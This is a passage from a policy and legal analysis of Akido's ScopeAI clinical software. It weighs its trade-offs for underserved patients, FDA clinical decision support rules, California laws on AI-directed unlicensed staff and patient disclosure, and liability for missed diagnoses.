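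By Akido's figures, one doctor can look after 200 patients in the old way or 350 with ScopeAI. Suppose 350 people need care. In the old way, 150 of them get none. If the doctor uses ScopeAI and each patient gets only 60% of the benefit of the old kind of care, the total benefit is still higher, equivalent to 210 patients getting the full benefit instead of 200. Below about 57%, the total would be lower. But even at 60%, the original 200 patients are all worse off. Akido could avoid much of this loss by keeping the sickest patients with the doctor and using ScopeAI mainly for people who had no care before.

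A third option is to pay for more clinicians. At the old caseload, caring for the other 150 people would take three quarters of another doctor's time, or about $225,000 a year at the salary assumed earlier. USC Street Medicine sends clinicians to patients, and each of its teams cares for about 400 people a year. But the City of Los Angeles pays for most of this, and Siegler says people committed enough to do the work are hard to find. So the choice between ScopeAI and a doctor depends partly on how much the public is willing to spend on homeless patients. Akido didn't create that shortage of money, but if its model becomes the standard low-cost option, officials may feel less pressure to fund anything better.

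Keeping AI away from poor patients can also put them at a disadvantage. In *Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap* (2025), Sam Amirfar, an administrator at a Brooklyn hospital that mainly serves people with low incomes, observes that such hospitals and their patients were often the last to benefit from electronic records and telemedicine. Amirfar fears the same will happen with AI, particularly as insurers use it to deny claims while poorer hospitals struggle to afford comparable tools. Goodridge and Blackstock's objection to experimenting on the poor is therefore a stronger argument against using AI on them first without finding out whether it works. It doesn't justify making them wait until everyone else has the technology.

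The Bay Area programme is a good opportunity to test the competing claims about ScopeAI. If more people want to join than the partners can take at first, a lottery would be a fair way to decide who starts now and who starts in six months. Comparing the two groups would test Samant's claim that ScopeAI is better than waiting, and would provide the comparison that the 55% figure lacks. Medi-Cal's payment records could show visits to every hospital, including those by people who had left the programme. Where there are enough doctors, a second lottery could assign patients to either an outreach worker using ScopeAI or a street doctor, which would test Goodridge and Blackstock's claim that ScopeAI is worse than a doctor.

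## Is it legal, and what must patients be told?

California law lets doctors use AI and, in many cases, approve a plan for a patient they have never spoken to. Akido's main legal risk comes from the interview, in which software chooses the questions and an unlicensed assistant asks them. On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that limits what AI may direct unlicensed clinic staff to do. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bears directly on Akido's assistant-led visits.

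### Is ScopeAI a medical device?

Software that helps to diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device under federal law, and many devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they go on sale. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support software, which advises clinicians. MIT Technology Review reported two views of ScopeAI in September 2025. Glenn Cohen, a law professor at Harvard, thought a "doctor in a box" would likely need approval. Akido argued that ScopeAI needs none because a doctor must review its recommendations. Neither the FDA nor the Medical Board of California, which licenses the state's doctors, would rule on the system from a written description.

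Software must meet all four conditions to qualify for the exemption, and a doctor's signature is not one of them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets each one. This guidance isn't binding, but it shows which products the agency means to regulate.

| Condition for the exemption | How ScopeAI compares | Does it qualify? |
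|---|---|---|
| Does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors | Works from a transcript of the conversation | Yes, if it uses only the words |
| Works with medical information about the patient or accepted medical knowledge | Uses symptoms and history, but learned from 10 million "cases" of unclear origin | Probably |
| Gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement | Gives a doctor ranked diagnoses and a plan, but gives its questions to an unlicensed assistant | Yes for the diagnoses, unclear for the rest |
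| Lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely mainly on the software | Gives the doctor a summary and reasons | Depends on what else she sees and how much time she has |

A transcript of a patient's words shouldn't count as a signal, but the sound of the voice might. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a March meeting for industry, an official said that software would likely fall outside the exemption if it analysed voice characteristics to help diagnose mental illness. If Akido trained ScopeAI to detect wheezing or slurred speech, the software might become safer but would be more likely to count as a device. Using a single blood pressure reading or a doctor's written report of a heart tracing wouldn't make ScopeAI a device, but analysing the tracing itself would.

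The condition about medical information is harder to apply to a language model. The FDA accepts sources such as textbooks, clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed studies. It says it would still regulate software that bases a specific diagnosis on information nobody can trace to them. A doctor can look up a guideline that ScopeAI cites, but not the thousands of old cases that may have influenced its ranking.

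On the diagnoses themselves, Akido's argument is a good deal stronger under the 2026 guidance than it was when Cohen commented on it. The FDA accepts software that gives a professional a prioritised list of options. One of its examples, which is close to ScopeAI, is software that suggests a differential diagnosis from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory results for a professional to review and finalise. If only one diagnosis is plausible, the software may suggest only that one. Such software is technically still a device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against it. In *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026), Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan of the University of Maryland wrote that the agency had relaxed key requirements.

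The treatment plan is less likely to qualify for the same leniency, which the FDA extends to a single recommended treatment only when no other would be clinically appropriate. Doctors can choose among several drugs for stable angina, so a draft that names only one looks more like an instruction than a list of options. Akido could reduce this risk by having ScopeAI show the alternatives.

The questions on the medical assistant's screen may be subject to FDA regulation because the assistant may not count as a health professional. The FDA defines a health professional as someone licensed, registered or certified by a state or other governing body, and California doesn't license medical assistants. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, who are not health professionals, is a device. The agency can also assess each function of a product separately, so it could exempt the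 doctor's note and still regulate the prompts. Akido's best reply is that a question is not a recommendation. That argument works for "Does it hurt when you rest?", but not for a statement on the screen that the patient can safely go home.

### Can the doctor review ScopeAI's reasoning independently?

Akido and Cohen disagree mainly about this condition. A company can require a doctor to sign every plan without giving her any way to judge whether the plan is right. The FDA recommends telling her which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how its developers built it and how it performed in clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or varies widely. The FDA also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected information for each patient.

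ScopeAI's "justification log" gives a doctor only part of what she needs to judge its suggestions independently. If the log lists "tightness on the stairs" as a reason for suspecting angina, she can check the transcript and apply her own training. But she can't tell how often ScopeAI misses valve disease in 61-year-old men unless Akido gives her the test results. Akido may share more with its own doctors than with the public. A note such as "nobody asked about other medicines" could help her judge for herself more than another paragraph of reasons would.

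Using a language model doesn't rule out the exemption. At the March meeting, the FDA said such software may qualify if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis of its recommendations. The agency may ask for usability testing if it has doubts, though it has not recommended a particular test. Planting errors in drafts, as suggested earlier, would also provide useful evidence.

Urgent cases are the most likely to fall outside the exemption. The FDA thinks professionals making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the software's reasoning and are more prone to automation bias. It still regulates software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. Akido uses ScopeAI in cardiology and street medicine, where it will sometimes interview people who need an ambulance. An alarm for chest pain at rest would protect those patients but could make that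 part of the software a medical device. Akido should include the alarm and seek FDA clearance if required.

Akido's claim that doctors can see four or five times as many patients weakens its case for the exemption. In the FDA's own examples of exempt software, the professional has "sufficient time and training" to understand the basis of the advice. The FDA is concerned with how urgent the patient's condition is rather than how busy the doctor is, but a doctor with four minutes for each note is short of time even when the patient isn't in danger.

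The note probably qualifies, or falls under the FDA's policy of not enforcing the rules, when the doctor has the transcript, knows the software's limits and has time to disagree. Cohen's description fits better when she merely signs the note. Companies can ask the FDA to decide formally whether a product is a device, but no such request or decision about ScopeAI seems to be public as of early December 2026.

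### What does California require of the doctor?

Only a licensed human may practise medicine in California, so ScopeAI may not diagnose or treat anyone on its own. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of AB 1979, the bill that Newsom signed, explains that the state's Medical Practice Act lets doctors use AI as a tool. The Act also lets them diagnose and treat patients without a live conversation if this meets the standard of care, which is the skill and care that reasonably careful doctors would use in similar circumstances.

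Before prescribing, a doctor must also carry out an "appropriate prior examination". The law allows her to do this remotely, even through a questionnaire, again subject to the standard of care. The same arrangement can therefore be lawful for one patient and negligent for another. Approving treatment for seasonal allergies from a good history is easy to defend, but prescribing nitroglycerin to a 61-year-old man with a tight chest is much harder to defend when nobody has listened to his heart.

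Federal law is stricter about controlled drugs, including buprenorphine, a common treatment for opioid addiction. A doctor who has never examined the patient in person generally needs at least a live conversation by video or telephone before prescribing them. An outreach worker's interview in Akido's street programme would therefore not usually be enough for a new patient to start buprenorphine. The patient could still get it within 24 hours, but the doctor would have to call the patient first.

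### Where do AI-generated questions fall?

Medical assistants in California do simple, routine tasks under the supervision of a doctor or certain other licensed professionals. *Medical Assistants*, a presentation by a lawyer for the Medical Board (Webb, 2020), lists what the rules allow. Assistants may "collect and record patient data" and basic information about a patient's present and past conditions. They may not diagnose, interpret test results or decide that a patient needs a test. In the breathlessness demonstration described earlier, an assistant could perform the spirometry ScopeAI proposed only after a licensed professional had ordered it.

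The list supports Akido up to a point. Clinics have long had assistants ask patients why they have come and what medicines they take, and paper questionnaires often include questions that depend on earlier answers. An assistant who reads from ScopeAI's screen uses no more medical judgement than one who reads from a form.

On the other hand, the Medical Board of California's *Physicians and Surgeons*, a guidance page for the public and the profession, bars assistants from any task that "requires assessment" and from independently triaging patients by telephone. Deciding what to ask a patient whose chest feels tight is a form of assessment that doctors train for years to do well. The Board also says it is "not legal to use them to replace highly trained, licensed professionals". An interview that prepares a doctor to speak to the patient seems safe under these rules, but it comes much closer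 to replacing the doctor if it is the only history she ever gets.

According to the Board, a supervising professional must be on the premises while a medical assistant performs technical support services. If the interview counts as such a service, a doctor reviewing notes at home can't be the only supervisor. The Physician Assistant Board's *Supervision of Medical Assistants by Physician Assistants* confirms that a physician assistant can fill this role, so Akido could keep one at each clinic while doctors review notes elsewhere, though this would add to the cost of the visit.

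Outreach workers on the street are in a weaker legal position, because the rules for medical assistants cover work in a medical office or clinic. Outreach workers have no special legal permission to support medical care, so they may do only what any member of the public may do, such as asking someone how they feel and telling a doctor the answer. The Medical Board does not appear to have addressed whether they may also conduct a full medical interview from an iPad.

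### What changes in January 2027?

Until now, Akido could argue that nobody in the interview was practising medicine without a licence, because the assistant was only reading and the software wasn't a person. AB 1979 makes this argument harder. Under the July 2026 version that the Medical Board of California analysed, a clinic may not use AI to direct, guide, supervise or instruct unlicensed staff in any clinical function that legally requires a licence, or to perform such a function independently.

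Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026) describes the same two bans in the bill that lawmakers sent to Newsom, and gives their start date as 1 January 2027. Licensing boards will enforce them. If a violation amounts to practising without a licence, a board can seek a court order to stop it.

AB 1979 does not redefine which functions need a licence, so it leaves open whether reading out ScopeAI's questions is data collection or assessment. If it is only data collection, Akido may continue. If it is assessment, the assistants were probably already exceeding their role, and Akido's use of the software to direct them will also become a violation when the law takes effect. The Medical Board could settle the question for everyone by publishing guidance on AI-led interviews before then.

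The ban on AI performing licensed functions "independently" should be less of a problem, because a doctor approves the diagnosis. But the more notes a doctor signs without reading them properly, the more independently the software works in practice. Clinics must also take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can exercise their own judgement. Letting doctors take as long as they need, or see any patient they are unsure about, would be a reasonable step, but a quota of 80 notes a day would suggest that a clinic was not protecting their judgement.

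Akido could avoid most of the uncertainty by having registered nurses conduct the interviews, since their licence allows them to assess patients. But under the earlier assumptions, replacing the nine assistants with nurses earning $130,000 a year would raise the cost of a visit from about $48 to about $84 and eliminate the saving. Akido could instead have a doctor or nurse practitioner speak to every patient after the assistant's interview, which would preserve part of the saving and probably improve the care.

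The new law, AB 1979, poses little risk to the doctor-led version of ScopeAI that Akido described in July. It allows AI to handle documentation that doesn't involve professional judgement, and a licensed doctor may take advice on what to ask. Hospitals had opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, but the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the association's final position as neutral, which suggests that hospitals expect to keep using such tools.

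### What differs in New York and Rhode Island?

Neither state seems to have a law like AB 1979, so the older rules on who may practise medicine matter more there. New York doesn't license medical assistants, and its guidance for them rules out triage. An assistant is probably allowed to read out questions that a doctor will follow up, but might not be allowed to conduct an interview that determines which patients need to see the doctor. This problem doesn't arise for the ride-share drivers who talk to a physician by video.

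Rhode Island appears to leave more to the supervising doctor. *The Role of the Medical Assistant in Your Office Practice*, from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, warns that state laws may not clearly define the limits of an assistant's role and suggests that doctors ask their state medical board for written guidance when in doubt. An independent family practice in Rhode Island would be wise to do this before its assistants start conducting ScopeAI interviews, though the practice has much less reason to worry if the doctor still leads the visit.

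Other states are taking different approaches. *Doctor Who?*, a newsletter from the digital health investment firm Rock Health, reports that Delaware has barred AI from holding medical licences, while in Utah the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions autonomously. A network operating in several states may therefore need a different routine in each.

### What must patients be told?

An Akido medical assistant told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that she tells patients an AI will be listening to gather information for the doctor, but doesn't tell them that it suggests diagnoses. Ezekiel Emanuel, a professor of health policy and medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, objected that patients might not realise how much an algorithm influences their care. Other Akido clinics may do this differently, and the company may have changed its instructions since then.

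The assistant's words could mislead patients because they describe an ambient scribe quite well. A patient may reasonably assume that the software takes notes while a doctor does the thinking.

California's disclosure law, AB 3030, might not prevent this misunderstanding. Since 1 January 2025, it has required clinics that use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information to include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human (ArentFox Schiff, *California Requires Disclaimers for Health Care Providers’ AI-Generated Patient Communications*). It covers both spoken and written messages, but exempts any that a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed (California Legislature, 2024).

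Under the exemption, the diagnosis and treatment plan from a ScopeAI visit probably need no disclaimer, because a doctor reviews them before the patient hears them. The questions may need one, because no licensed person reviews them before the assistant reads them aloud. Many assistants hold a certificate from a private organisation, but this is unlikely to make them certified providers under the law. Akido could argue that a question doesn't convey clinical information, which is plausible for "Where does it hurt?" but less so for "Since you have heart failure, are your ankles more swollen than usual?"

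The law on recording is clearer. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to a recording, so an assistant there needs the patient's consent. New York and Rhode Island generally require the consent of only one person in the conversation, who could be the assistant. But consent to a recording doesn't cover everything a company might do with it. According to the Medical Board of California, the state's medical privacy law generally requires providers to get authorisation before using identifiable medical information for anything unnecessary to the patient's care. That could include training ScopeAI to treat future patients. Akido could remove identifying details or ask patients for permission, but it does not appear to have explained publicly which it does.

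California's other rules add little. The Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to tell patients that they use AI. Under AB 489, an AI system may not misrepresent itself as a licensed health professional (Medical Board of California, *Legislative Analysis*, 2025). An assistant who introduces herself honestly and reads from a screen doesn't break that rule.

That leaves the general duty to obtain informed consent, which requires doctors to disclose what a patient would reasonably need to know before deciding on treatment. Courts haven't settled whether this includes the use of AI. Akido could argue that using ScopeAI is like consulting a textbook or a colleague, which doctors don't usually mention to patients. Unlike a textbook, though, ScopeAI interviews the patient. A patient who knew that the doctor had only read a note might mention a symptom again, or ask for a physical exam before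 taking a new medicine.

Doctors may also have to tell patients about a financial interest in Akido. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal research or financial interests that might affect their medical judgement. A doctor who held Akido shares, or earned a bonus for each note she signed, might have such an interest. How Akido pays its reviewing doctors is not public.

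Akido could answer Emanuel's objection by having the assistant spend about 20 seconds explaining the visit to the patient. She would say that she isn't a doctor or nurse, that the software records the visit, chooses her questions and suggests what might be wrong, and that a doctor will check its suggestions. She would also say whether the doctor will speak to the patient and, if not, how to ask for a conversation. Some patients would refuse, and for those with no other access to care the choice may be a poor one, as the dispute over street medicine shows. But if many would refuse the visit once they understood it, that is a reason to explain it to them.

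### Who answers for a missed diagnosis?

Suppose the doctor in the earlier example had signed ScopeAI's first plan at home, and the man with the undetected valve problem had fainted after taking nitroglycerin and broken his hip. He could sue the doctor for negligence. The software's recommendation wouldn't excuse her, because her own decision has to meet the standard of care. The court would have to decide whether a careful doctor would have prescribed nitroglycerin before anyone had listened to his heart.

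He could also sue the clinic. Employers are generally liable for their staff's negligence, so the claim might cover an assistant who noticed an error in the transcript and didn't correct it. The clinic itself could also be at fault, for instance if it gave the doctor too little time for each note. The Medical Board of California holds physicians responsible for the appropriate use of unlicensed staff, which puts the reviewing doctor at further risk for an interview she didn't attend.

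A claim against the developer is less predictable. The patient might argue that a reasonable developer would have made the software ask about other medicines or recommend a physical exam. Courts are still working out when software counts as a defective product. Rock Health describes a Florida lawsuit against OpenAI by a man who says ChatGPT told him to "wait it out" when he had a life-threatening blood clot in his lung. No doctor reviewed the advice before he received it, whereas ScopeAI's developer could argue that a doctor had the chance to stop the mistake.

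California law already bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. An analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites this rule, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Defendants can still blame another person, such as the doctor.

A second bill, AB 2575, would also have restricted that defence. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), developers and clinics could not have argued that a clinician's failure to override the software broke the legal link between their own conduct and the harm. They could still have offered evidence that the clinician shared the blame. The bill would also have protected staff from retaliation for overriding or relying on the software, and required clinics to give them written details of its training, testing and known risks. The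 FDA recommends providing much of this information for independent review. The California Medical Association and many business groups opposed the bill, and a coalition of opponents argued that it would overwhelm clinicians with disclosures and create perverse incentives. Newsom vetoed it on 30 September, the day he signed AB 1979, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

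The veto leaves Akido's doctors legally exposed. A doctor at an ordinary hospital who relied on bad software can join her employer in blaming the seller. At Akido, the employer and the developer are part of the same business. Her best defence might be that ScopeAI misled her or that she had too many notes to review, and either argument would damage the company that may be paying for her lawyer. Doctors who review ScopeAI's notes should find out whether their insurance provides them with their own lawyer.

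Common ownership has advantages for patients. Akido can't easily tell an injured patient to pursue an outside supplier. Its records should include the recording, the draft, the doctor's changes and the time she took, so a court could find out if she approved a complicated plan in 40 seconds. Akido also bears more of the cost of ScopeAI's mistakes than a seller that could leave it to customers, which gives Akido a good reason to fix them. The drawback is that no outside hospital negotiates with the developer over who pays when the software fails.

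Akido's clinics and software may still be legally separate. California generally bars companies that aren't owned by licensed professionals from practising medicine, so businesses like Akido often manage a medical corporation that a doctor owns on paper. This separation could affect how much compensation an injured patient receives. In 2026 California caps compensation for pain and suffering in a malpractice case against a doctor at $470,000, or $650,000 if the patient died. A claim that the software itself was defective may fall outside those caps. That would give a patient reason to blame ScopeAI's design for a mistake that Akido would have reason to attribute to the doctor.
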